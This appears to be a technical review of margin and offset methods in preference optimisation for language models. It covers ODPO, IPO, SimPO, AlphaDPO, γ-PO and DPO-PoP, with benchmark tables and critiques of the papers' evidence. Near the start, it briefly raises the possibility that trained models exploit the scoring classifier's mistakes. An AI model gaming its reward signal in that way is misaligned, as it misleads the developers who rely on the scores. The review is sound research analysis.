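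If the toxicity offsets were all negative, ODPO learned faster than plain DPO even though it gave every pair a smaller initial gradient weight. This is probably because it concentrated on the informative pairs. A pair with a score difference of 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.47, 48 times that of a pair with a difference of 0.01, whereas plain DPO weights both equally. The optimisers commonly used to train language models largely compensate for gradients that are small overall, so the pairs' relative weights matter more than their average weight.

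A further limitation is that, in the sentiment task, the same classifier chose the winner, supplied the offset and measured the result. The toxicity task seems to have used its classifier in the same way. DPO learned only which response the classifier scored higher, while ODPO also learned by how much, so it isn't surprising that this helped ODPO raise the classifier's scores. The experiments show that the size of a score difference is useful for optimising that score, but they do not test whether people would find the results better or whether the models learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

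### Summarisation results

The summarisation experiment avoids this circularity because people supplied the ratings and GPT-4 judged the results. Amini and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already trained to summarise Reddit posts, and 20,000 posts about relationships. They set β to 0.5 for both methods. GPT-4 then compared summaries of 100 test posts, which the models generated at five temperatures (a higher temperature makes word choice more random).

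| Temperature | ODPO's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 48% |
| 1 | 57% |

The average win rate is 53.6%. With 100 posts, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so only the 62% is clearly different from an even split. If the methods were equally good, a result that far from 50% would have about a 2% probability, but with five temperatures the chance of seeing at least one such result is closer to 10%. Combining the temperatures doesn't give 500 independent comparisons, because all five temperatures use the same two models.

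ODPO looks somewhat better than DPO when GPT-4 compares each model's summaries with human-written ones. Its average win rate was higher at every temperature, and Amini and colleagues report significant differences at 0 and 0.5. However, the direct comparison between ODPO and DPO was almost even at a temperature of 0. Summarisation is the best test of whether demanding a larger gap for stronger preferences works, because it was the only task in which every offset was zero or positive. The evidence from it is weakly favourable at most.

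### Changing the function and the coefficient

Amini and colleagues also tried two other formulas on the sentiment task with 5,000 pairs. One used the score difference itself as the offset, and the other used the difference between the logarithms of the rewards. The table shows the results of all three formulas for three example pairs, with the starting push in brackets.

| Probability that each review is positive | Logarithm of the difference | Difference itself | Difference between the logarithms |
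|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.64 (0.66) | 1.90 (0.87) | 3.66 (0.98) |
| 0.98 and 0.88 | −2.30 (0.09) | 0.10 (0.52) | 0.05 (0.51) |
| 0.12 and 0.02 | −2.30 (0.09) | 0.10 (0.52) | 1.79 (0.86) |

Only the first formula can give a negative offset, which sets a lower requirement than plain DPO, so the other two fit the description of ODPO better. The third formula also gives a much larger offset to a pair of negative reviews than to a pair of positive ones that differ by the same amount.

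All three offset formulas did better than plain DPO overall, but the logarithm of the difference gave the best trade-off. It reached a positive-sentiment probability of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4, while the unscaled difference reached 0.8 only at a divergence of around 1. The remaining formula fell between the two. The logarithm was also the formula that most often required a smaller gap than plain DPO, which suggests that much of ODPO's advantage comes from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores. Requiring larger gaps for clear pairs may also help, since the unscaled difference beat plain DPO too.

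The paper doesn't include two simple comparisons that would help to separate these effects. A developer could train plain DPO after removing the pairs with the smallest score differences, or multiply each pair's plain loss by 2d / (1 + d), which gives the pair the same gradient as ODPO at the start of training without subtracting an offset. If either did as well as ODPO, the offset would be unnecessary.

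The last experiment varied α from 0 to 1 on 7,500 sentiment pairs, with β fixed at 0.5. With a logarithmic offset, the starting push on a pair is dᵅ / (1 + dᵅ), so raising α strengthens the push when d is above 1 and weakens it when d is between 0 and 1.

| Score difference | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The models that produced the most positive reviews used α = 1. Amini and colleagues report that higher values of α can increase the reward but also increase divergence, and that the models on the Pareto front with the least divergence used smaller values. The effect on divergence is uncertain, though, because in their separate comparison with the same β and number of pairs, ODPO with its usual offset diverged less on average than plain DPO (3.09 against 4.13), with overlapping intervals.

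It is also unclear whether the default of 1 is the best choice for α. The paper gives α = 1 for the main experiment, but the repository's example command for the sentiment task sets α to 0.5 and β to 0.7. The highest rewards came from the largest α tested, so a still larger value might have done better.

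## Choosing a constant, adaptive or comparison-based offset

ODPO needs a score or a strength label for every pair, but several other methods don't. SLiC-HF, IPO and SimPO use the same offset for all pairs, which treats every preference as equally strong. AlphaDPO and γ-PO compute each pair's offset from the model being trained, so the offset depends on that model's current gap between the two responses. In DPO-PoP, annotators compare two preferences and say which is stronger, which ranks the preferences by strength but doesn't give numbers.

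### One target for every pair

SLiC-HF, which Amini and colleagues included in their sentiment experiment, combines a hinge loss with ordinary language-model training on the winners. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give its loss as

max(0, δ − log π(w | x) + log π(l | x)) − λ log π(w | x).

The first term has zero gradient once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by δ. The second term, weighted by λ, continues to raise the winner's probability. The loss uses no reference model.

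Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the reference model and uses a squared loss:

loss = (log-ratio gap − 1/(2τ))².

IPO penalises a gap above its target of 1/(2τ) as much as one the same distance below it. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness of DPO. *SLIME* (2026) summarises their argument that when preferences are deterministic, DPO's implicit rewards tend to infinity and the penalty for leaving the reference model stops working.

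The pushes below are calculated for a target of 1, using each method's own kind of gap and leaving out SLiC-HF's second term. The last column is for the logistic loss with an offset.

| Gap | Hinge | Squared | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | −6 | 0.05 |

The gradient of the squared loss has no upper limit, so badly misranked pairs can dominate training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* points out that the size of IPO's gradient at a gap of zero is 1/τ, so a developer who lowers τ to give the model more freedom also makes the first steps larger. Lowering β in DPO makes them smaller.

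IPO gives every pair the same gap only if the labels for each pair all agree. If a share p of voters prefers the winner, the loss is lowest at a gap of (2p − 1)/(2τ), a result that Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive for randomly flipped labels in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. With τ at 0.1, the gap is 5 when voters are unanimous, and 1, 2.5 and 4.9 for majorities of 60%, 75% and 99%. The gap therefore reflects agreement among voters, as it does in plain DPO, but it rises linearly with p and has a maximum. With one label per pair, a model flexible enough to fit every pair would give all of them a gap of 5, whether the losing response misspelled a name or gave dangerous medical advice.

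The logistic loss has no such resting point when the labels agree, and Xu and colleagues note that an offset doesn't create one. For a pair trained in isolation, an offset of m has the same effect as starting with a gap m lower. Solving their equation with the offset included gives a reward gap that eventually approaches

m + log(β²t),

where t is training time. An offset of 1 thus adds 1 to the gap in the long run, which is what training about 2.7 times as long would add. Seen this way, a constant offset is closer to a change in training length than to a statement about preference strength.

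### SimPO's target margin

SimPO defines the reward as β times the average log-probability of a response's tokens:

loss = −log σ((β/|w|) log π(w | x) − (β/|l|) log π(l | x) − γ),

where |w| and |l| are the two responses' lengths in tokens. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ, which they call the target reward margin, of 0.5 to 1.5. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the target is a difference of 0.5 in average log-probability, so the winner's tokens must be about 1.65 times as probable as the loser's on (geometric) average.

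Meng and colleagues compare γ to the home advantage in Bradley–Terry models of sport. The analogy is imperfect because the home team is known before the match, whereas SimPO always applies the handicap to the response that won.

The SimPO paper tested the method by removing its two main features one at a time. The Base setting started from a Mistral model trained on open data and used UltraFeedback's responses. The Instruct setting started from a finished chat model, sampled five responses to each prompt and used a small reward model to pick the best and worst. The figures are percentage win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled, and Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts.

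| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |

Removing the target margin lowered SimPO's score by about five points in the Base setting and about one in the Instruct setting, where SimPO kept most of its lead over DPO. Removing length normalisation lowered the score more in both settings and led the model to produce long, repetitive text.

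Comparing SimPO with the other two constant-target methods also suggests that the constant target isn't the main reason for SimPO's performance. The comparison uses length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, measured after Meng and colleagues tuned each method.

| Setting | Before preference training | SLiC-HF | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Base | 8.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
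| Mistral, Instruct | 17.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3, Base | 6.2 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3, Instruct | 26.0 | 26.9 | 35.6 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

SLiC-HF and IPO did worse than plain DPO in all four settings, so a constant target isn't enough to beat DPO. Both methods differ from SimPO in several ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the target.

As Meng and colleagues increased γ, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger values also spread the reward gaps more widely and lowered the average log-likelihood of the winning responses. Choosing γ by ranking accuracy would therefore give too large a value.

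Xu and colleagues add a soft label of 0.95 to SimPO to try to stop the gaps from growing. They report the highest average scores of the methods compared on IFEval, a test of instruction following, for three models. They present this as confirmation that a finite target is usable, but the target can't have had much influence on training and probably didn't improve the scores. With their β of 0.1 and margin of 0.5, the push to widen the gap reaches zero only when the average log-probabilities differ by about 30. Since the winner's average can't exceed zero, the loser's tokens would need an average probability of at most about one in ten trillion. For two equally probable responses, the soft label only reduces the push from 0.51 to 0.46.

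### Offsets computed from the model's gaps

*AlphaDPO* starts from SimPO and varies the offset from pair to pair. Training first computes the gap M between the two DPO implicit rewards. It subtracts the mean of M over the training data and divides by the standard deviation, giving a standardised value M*. It then subtracts

offset = γ + α M*

from SimPO's gap, treating the offset as a fixed number so that the model can't lower the loss by changing it. Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 0.1, and M has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A pair with an M of 5 gets an offset of 0.7, and a pair with an M of −1 gets 0.4. Ambiguous and misranked pairs thus have less to achieve than pairs the model already separates well.

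The paper claims that α = 0 gives SimPO and α = 1 gives DPO. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow from the formula. Leave out the standardisation and the length normalisation, and write u for β times the difference between the two log-probabilities under the model in training and u₀ for the same quantity under the reference model. Then

u − γ − αM = (1 − α)u + αu₀ − γ.

At α = 1, u disappears, so every pair would keep the same push throughout training, however wide its gap became. In DPO, the push weakens as the gap widens. Raising α slows that weakening, so part of AlphaDPO's effect may again resemble longer training.

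*AlphaDPO* reports a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and a win rate of 35.7% on Arena-Hard for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, which introduced γ-PO, reports 54.3% and 31.5% for SimPO with a Llama 3 model of the same size. These results suggest that AlphaDPO gains about four points over SimPO on each benchmark, but the γ-PO paper cautions that scores depend on evaluation settings, including the version of the AlpacaEval software. Although the two papers share three authors, the γ-PO experiments don't compare against AlphaDPO.

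γ-PO also lowers the offset for ambiguous pairs, by a different route. It holds the average offset at a chosen value and redistributes it to make the total loss as small as possible, with a penalty, weighted by τ, for departing from equal offsets. Taking some offset away from a pair with a small gap saves more loss than giving it to a pair with a large gap adds. Offset therefore moves from uncertain pairs to clear ones until the penalty balances the saving. At the balance, each offset is proportional to exp(−c σ(offset − gap)), where c is smaller for a larger τ. The σ lies between 0 and 1, so no offset can become extreme. A calculated example with three pairs, an average offset of 0.5 and c = 1 gives:

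| Reward gap | γ-PO offset | Push with a constant offset | Push with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The paper says this suppresses noise from ambiguous pairs, but in the example the push on them hardly changes. The offsets also stay positive, so no pair gets a weaker push than it would with no offset. ODPO's logarithmic offset, which can be strongly negative, reduces the influence of close pairs far more.

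| Base model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.8 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 60.3 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3 | 33.3 | 39.0 | 54.3 | 59.0 | 64.8 |

These runs are also an independent check on SimPO. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four models, but on Arena-Hard it scored lower than DPO with Llama 3 and with Gemma 2, where the gap was five points.

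γ-PO improved on SimPO in all eight comparisons. (The advertised average gain of 4.4% is relative to the best competing method, not in percentage points.) Three of the four gains on AlpacaEval 2 are below two points, close to the standard error of about 1.4 that the paper gives for raw win rates. The Arena-Hard gains are mostly larger, but an adaptive offset may not be responsible for them. With Llama 3, uniform label smoothing, which treats all pairs alike, raised SimPO's score from 31.5 to 36.5, almost as far as γ-PO did. With Qwen, applying γ-PO to plain DPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 14 points, but two other modifications of DPO raised it by 7 and 11. When three different changes all help that much, the baseline run probably went badly.

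Deliberately flipping labels tests the noise explanation more directly. On AlpacaEval 2, γ-PO's advantage with Mistral was 1.9 points with the original labels, 2.0 with 10% flipped and 1.4 with 20% flipped. On Arena-Hard it grew slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4 and then 3.2. If γ-PO worked mainly by suppressing wrong labels, adding more of them should have increased its advantage more clearly.

Methods published in 2026 differ in which pairs they give larger targets. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, filter out pairs that seem noisy, then add a loss that pushes hardest on pairs with gaps near the median and hardly at all on pairs with gaps far above it. They report average improvements of 3.4% in length-controlled win rate and 5.2% in raw win rate for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The filtering formula as printed keeps pairs with small gaps and discards those with large ones, the opposite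 of what the text describes.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the largest margins to pairs whose responses have low probability under the reference model. The paper also offers a constant margin, which is the dataset average of γ times the sum of the two responses' inverse probabilities. As written, this formula is unworkable for long text because a few long responses would determine the average. For example, a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has an inverse probability of about 10³⁰. The margin is also unrelated to preference strength, because swapping the winner and the loser leaves it unchanged.

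Two other methods do not set an offset for each pair. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's γ is hard to interpret across datasets whose gaps differ in size, and sets the target as a ratio based on the gaps before training. It minimises the distance between each gap and its target, so, as with IPO, gaps above the target are penalised as well as gaps below it. *SP^2DPO* (2026) keeps the target fixed and gives each pair its own β, computed in advance from an analysis of the pair's meaning. Raising β makes training finish with a pair sooner, whereas raising the offset prolongs it. With β at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the push on the log-ratio gap is three times as strong at the start (0.15 against 0.05), but only about half as strong once the gap reaches 10 (0.014 against 0.027).

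### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues obtain offsets from comparisons between preferences. An annotator sees two preference pairs, usually with different prompts, and says in which pair the winner leads by more. Their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), then trains on the stronger pair and uses the weaker pair's current gap as the offset:

loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger pair − gap of the weaker pair).

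Training applies a stop-gradient, which treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number. Without it, the model could lower the loss by shrinking that gap and eventually reversing the weaker preference. Because growing gaps made training unstable, Chittepu and colleagues also clip the offset to between 0 and 10 and compute it from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions.

All implicit rewards are zero at the start, so the offset is also zero and the method is the same as plain DPO. If both gaps later reach 3, the gradient weight on the stronger pair is 0.50, compared with 0.05 under plain DPO. The cap of 10 rarely has much effect, because with the paper's β of 0.1 it corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 100.

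With a comparison-based offset, annotators don't have to agree on what "much better" means, and the developer doesn't have to convert labels into log-odds. But annotators still have to judge whether an improvement in a joke is larger than one in medical advice, so the method relies on a common unit across prompts. It also uses only half of each judgement, because the annotator says one gap should be smaller than the other but the loss never pushes the smaller one down.

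A dataset of N preference pairs allows about N²/2 comparisons between them. Chittepu and colleagues use only kN, normally with k = 2, and choose them in one of two ways:

- Random sampling draws two pairs and asks which is the stronger. With k = 2, each pair takes part in four comparisons on average, and training uses it only when it is the stronger. The strongest pairs therefore appear about four times, middling ones twice and the weakest almost never.
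- Iterative sampling matches every pair with k weaker ones, so that training uses each pair equally often. This takes more annotation, because a pair that is stronger than only 5% of the others would need about 40 questions to find two weaker partners.

### The comparison with fixed and score-based offsets

Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs. They treated the differences between the dataset's scores as the true preference strengths and used them to label the strength comparisons. Accuracy is the share of test pairs ranked correctly, and correlation is between the learned gaps and the score differences. They used UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, to judge win rates against plain DPO. Most figures are averages over six runs.

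| Method | Accuracy | Correlation | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5 | | 11.7% |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as offset | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled loss | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
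| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The fixed offset did not change accuracy or correlation, as one would expect if it carries no information about individual pairs. Score-based offsets raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.34 and won 61% of comparisons with plain DPO. This is the clearest evidence in the table that a model can learn something about preference strength from the size of an offset. The win rate is partly circular evidence, because UltraRM, which judged the comparisons, was trained on the same kind of scores that supplied the offsets. On AlpacaEval 2, which has a different judge, the gain was only 0.7 points, within the error range.

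Random DPO-PoP used no numbers in training, yet it did better than score-based offsets on every measure except accuracy, where it was slightly worse. Its win-rate lead is within the error ranges, and its 1.8-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is close to them. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with win rates of 63% for random DPO-PoP and 59% for score-based offsets.

With k = 2, DPO-PoP trains on twice as many examples as the three other methods, so Chittepu and colleagues gave those methods a second pass through the data. Accuracy fell for all three. The win rate fell from 61.3% to 56.1% for score-based offsets, but rose from 54.9% to 57.6% for the fixed offset and from 53.7% to 59.5% for the scaled loss. None reached DPO-PoP's 62.4%. The second pass reversed the three methods' ranking by win rate, so the apparent advantage of score-based offsets over a fixed one depended on when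 training stopped.

They then tried a more realistic set-up with 5,000 pairs, in which GPT-4.1-mini answered the strength comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.8% | 0.12 | | 7.7% | 1,455 |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 61.5% | 0.10 | 53.1% | 8.4% | 1,476 |
| Score difference as offset | 61.3% | 0.10 | 56.9% | 10.4% | 1,518 |
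| Scaled loss | 64.0% | 0.15 | 50.7% | 8.1% | 1,469 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 63.0% | 0.14 | 62.2% | 11.1% | 1,580 |

Score-based offsets now lowered both accuracy and correlation, yet the model trained with them still won 56.9% of comparisons with plain DPO. RewardBench scores hardly differed between methods, ranging from 73.1 to 73.8. Longer responses may explain some of the wins, because the methods rank in the same order by win rate and by response length. But length can't easily explain all of them, since the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores also follow that order.

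The paper's claim of a 17-point advantage in win rate over score-based offsets when data are scarce comes from a third experiment, which used 7,500 pairs. In that experiment, Random DPO-PoP reached 77% with k at 4 or 8, against 60% for score-based offsets. With k = 1, which gives both methods the same number of training examples, it reached only 57%. The baselines had no extra passes in this experiment, so the 17-point gap combines the effect of the comparisons with the effect of more training.

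Chittepu and colleagues flipped half of the strength labels at random, which removes all information about which preference is stronger. The accuracy of iterative DPO-PoP rose slightly, but the correlations fell, and so did the win rate of random DPO-PoP. This test is close to shuffling the margins, which would show whether a reward model benefits from information about strength. Here the gain in accuracy didn't depend on that information, while the gains in correlation and win rate seemed to.

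A second noise test weakens the conclusion about generation. It flipped labels more often when two preferences were similar in strength, to a degree set by a temperature parameter. At the highest temperature, 16, a label is correct only 58% of the time even when the two preference strengths differ by 5 points. Random DPO-PoP had a win rate of 59% with these nearly random labels and 56% with much cleaner ones. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the moving offset itself rather than from the annotators' judgements.

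### Why better ranking can come with worse responses

Iterative DPO-PoP ranked 80% of test pairs correctly but won fewer comparisons than random DPO-PoP, which ranked 71% correctly. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version did better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones. Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although only mistakes on strong preferences reduce quality much.

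| Model | Correct on close pairs | Correct on clear pairs | Overall accuracy | Average quality lead of the response ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 95% | 67% | 1.06 |
| Second | 80% | 75% | 79% | 0.98 |

The second model is 12 points more accurate, yet following its rankings would lead to slightly worse responses. This doesn't explain how iterative DPO-PoP became so accurate on close pairs. Using every pair equally can't be enough to explain it, because plain DPO does the same and stays at 71%.

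Chittepu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For rewards linear in fixed features, they prove an upper bound on ranking error that contains the term √(Σ 1/m²), where m is each pair's margin. Iterative sampling includes more weak preferences, whose small margins enlarge this term, so they argue that it should generalise less well to unfamiliar data. But the theorem assumes that test and training data come from the same distribution, and iterative sampling ranked best in that setting. The term is also infinite if any margin is zero, as every DPO-PoP offset is at the start of training.

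Ranking and generation can also diverge for a more basic reason. A ranking test compares two given responses, while generation depends on how the model spreads probability over all possible responses. In DPO, the ranking also uses implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs where DPO gave the winner the higher implicit reward, the loser still had the higher average log-likelihood. Training had raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's on these pairs, but not enough to make the winner more likely per token.

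A wider gap doesn't even require the winner to become more probable. If a model could adjust each response separately, every training step on a pair would raise the winner's probability. But responses share the model's parameters. Let a and b be the gradients of log π(w | x) and log π(l | x), the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small step to widen the gap moves the parameters along a − b, which changes

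- the winner's log-probability in proportion to a·a − a·b,
- the loser's in proportion to a·b − b·b,
- the gap in proportion to |a − b|², which is never negative.

If the two gradients point the same way and have lengths a = 1 and b = 1.5, the winner's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the loser's by −0.75. The gap widens by 0.25 while both responses become less probable. This can happen when the responses are similar, because lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the labels don't cover their quality.

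The equations of Xu and colleagues can't show this effect because they assume that only two responses exist, so the winner must gain whatever the loser loses.

A positive offset makes the problem worse because it keeps pushing after the model has ranked the pair correctly. This fits Meng and colleagues' experiment with γ, in which accuracy kept rising while the winners became less probable and the win rate eventually fell. They suggest a trade-off between matching the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but leave it to future work. Falling likelihood isn't always harmful, since the win rate rose at first while likelihood fell.

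SLiC-HF's second term trains on the winners, which directly counteracts the fall in their likelihood. CPO and RRHF, which Meng and colleagues also tested, add the same term. All three methods had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four settings. A developer who sees the winners' likelihood collapse therefore has better reason to reduce the offset or stop training earlier than to expect such a term to restore quality.

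## Checking the ranking and calibration of the learned rewards

Margins and offsets change the size of reward gaps, which has little effect on overall ranking accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, and not treat its raw score as an absolute utility. Developers can start with four checks on held-out data: ranking accuracy at each strength level, the correlation between gaps and strength labels, the match between implied probabilities and people's votes, and the distribution of scores. The same checks work for DPO, with implicit rewards in place of a reward model's scores.

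### Why a growing average gap proves little

Lambert advises watching whether the average reward gap grows during training. This is a reasonable way to confirm that the model is learning something, but a poor way to compare models. Doubling every reward doubles the average gap without changing the order of any pair, and a margin is designed to widen gaps. On training pairs whose labels never conflict, the average gap can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

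Yu, Wu and colleagues (*LIONs*, 2024) compared the average gap on held-out pairs with the quality of the resulting model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by DPO on different amounts of data and for different lengths of time, with β fixed at 0.1. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Training pairs | Training compute (FLOPs) | Average gap | Ranking accuracy | Loss | Arena-Hard win rate |
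|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00 | 48.6% | 0.69 | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.21 | 69.2% | 0.63 | 10.7% |
| 100,000 | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.40 | 63.3% | 0.64 | 11.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.54 | 65.5% | 0.65 | 14.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.79 | 57.4% | 1.33 | 13.2% |

In Yu and colleagues' table, the average gap puts the five models in nearly the same order as the win rate does, although they conclude that it may not be a good indicator of final performance. It does better than ranking accuracy, which is highest for the second-worst model. But the average gap fails for the run where a developer most needs a warning, which used 15 times as much compute on 10,000 pairs as the other run of that size. That model has the widest average gap, 0.79, and a loss almost twice that of a model that gives every pair a gap of zero. If all its gaps were 0.79, the loss would be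 0.38. Its actual loss is 1.33, which means that the average combines large correct gaps with large wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues also looked at how training changed the winner's probability relative to the loser's. In the best run, this relative probability rose both on pairs the model had ranked correctly before training and on pairs it had ranked wrongly. In the overtrained run, large gains on the wrongly ranked pairs often came with losses on the correctly ranked ones. Reporting the average change separately for each group needs no extra labels and is more informative than a single average.

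### Ranking accuracy at each strength level

A developer can see where a margin has helped by computing accuracy on held-out pairs separately for each strength label. Accuracy should rise with the strength of the preference. The failure to look for is higher accuracy on the strongest label but lower accuracy on the weakest, which happened to a small degree with Llama 2's larger margins. Overall accuracy can hide this failure or the reverse, in which a model gets better at close pairs and worse at clear ones.

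A good reward model can still have low accuracy on close pairs. If 60% of people prefer one response, no model can predict a random person's choice more than 60% of the time. An accuracy of 57% is close to the maximum on such pairs but would be very poor on pairs with 90% agreement. To estimate the maximum at each level, developers need several votes on at least a sample of its pairs.

Splitting the test set also makes each figure noisier. At 75% accuracy, a standard error of one point requires about 1,900 pairs per label. Comparing two models on the same pairs requires fewer, because only the pairs they disagree on affect the comparison. Suppose a new model and an old one disagree on 60 of 1,000 pairs, and the new model is right on 38 of those. Its accuracy is 1.6 points higher, and if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

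### Correlation between gaps and strength labels

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap. To test whether larger gaps reflect stronger preferences, a developer can correlate the gaps with strength labels that training didn't use. Spearman's rank correlation suits this test because it compares ranks, so it doesn't assume that the steps between labels are equal.

HelpSteer's labels run from −3 to +3, with the sign indicating the preferred response. The developer should drop the sign and correlate the strength, from 1 to 3, with the winner's reward minus the loser's. Correlating the signed labels with the first response's reward minus the second's can give a high correlation even when the rewards contain no information about strength. Suppose a model always gives the better response a reward exactly 1 higher. If the six non-zero labels are equally common, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation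 between its signed gaps and the labels is 0.93. When the gap is measured as winner minus loser, it is always 1, so it can't correlate with strength.

A correlation near zero alongside good accuracy means the model has learned which responses people prefer but not by how much. A moderate correlation is harder to interpret, because annotators don't agree perfectly about strength. Chittepu and colleagues' correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 for implicit rewards could be poor or respectable, depending on how well a second set of strength scores would correlate with the first. Length can also produce a correlation if long winners get both large reward gaps and strong labels. Repeating the calculation among pairs with similar differences in length would show whether this has happened.

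Multiplying every gap by five leaves the correlation unchanged, so a model can pass this check and still be severely overconfident.

### Predicting the strength label

Afsharrad and colleagues used a stricter test, predicting the label itself. They fitted cut points after training for three models, which were the margin-trained model described earlier and two trained with the scaled and soft-label losses. They compared these with their symmetric ordinal model, which learned its cut points together with the rewards. All four were 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on HelpSteer2. The average error is in levels, so predicting "much better" for a pair labelled "slightly better" is an error of 2.

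| Loss | Exact label, training pairs | Exact label, test pairs | Within one level, test pairs | Average error, training pairs | Average error, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% | 1.32 | 2.67 |
| Margin | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 0.99 | 2.18 |
| Soft label | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Ordinal, joint training | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 0.44 | 1.06 |

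Joint training was clearly better on the 448 test pairs. It is also the only method in the table that beats always answering "equal", which would probably come within one level for about 55% of the pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues infer that fitting cut points after training can't recover the information learned through joint training. The training columns support a narrower explanation, overfitting. The average error roughly doubles from training pairs to test pairs for the margin and scaled losses, but hardly changes for soft labels, which discourage extreme gaps. For this test the models had made five passes through the data (the benchmark runs used eight), and the researchers fitted the cut points to the same training pairs. A fairer comparison would fit the cut points on half of the held-out pairs and test them on the other half, which would leave enough data for fitting because there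 are only six numbers to fit. Joint training might still do better, but its advantage would probably be smaller.

The paper's introduction reports that about 85% of predictions were within one level, and a later passage adds that about 55% were exact. These figures come from a different model, trained and validated on HelpSteer3. The relevant figures for HelpSteer2 are lower, at 72.5% and 29.7%. HelpSteer3 is several times larger, and most of its labels are near −2 or +2, so exact predictions are easier. Validation data also influenced the choice of checkpoint in the main experiments.

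### The size of the errors

Wrong rankings matter more when the model is confident about them. Afsharrad and colleagues measured how far the rejected response led in every pair that a model misranked on RewardBench. The plain Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors with an average lead of 3.83, and a few leads reached about 20. The ordinal model made 282 errors with an average lead of 0.50 and none above about 2.5. They call this an 87% reduction in error severity and take it as evidence of better calibration.

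But they measured both models in raw reward units and don't mention putting the rewards on a common scale. The ordinal loss includes a penalty on large cut points, which keeps the rewards small, while the plain loss doesn't limit them this way. In a separate run on HelpSteer3, the penalty kept the average rewards for preferred responses between about 0 and 2 and those for rejected ones between about −1 and −2. Dividing the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 as well, without changing any rankings.

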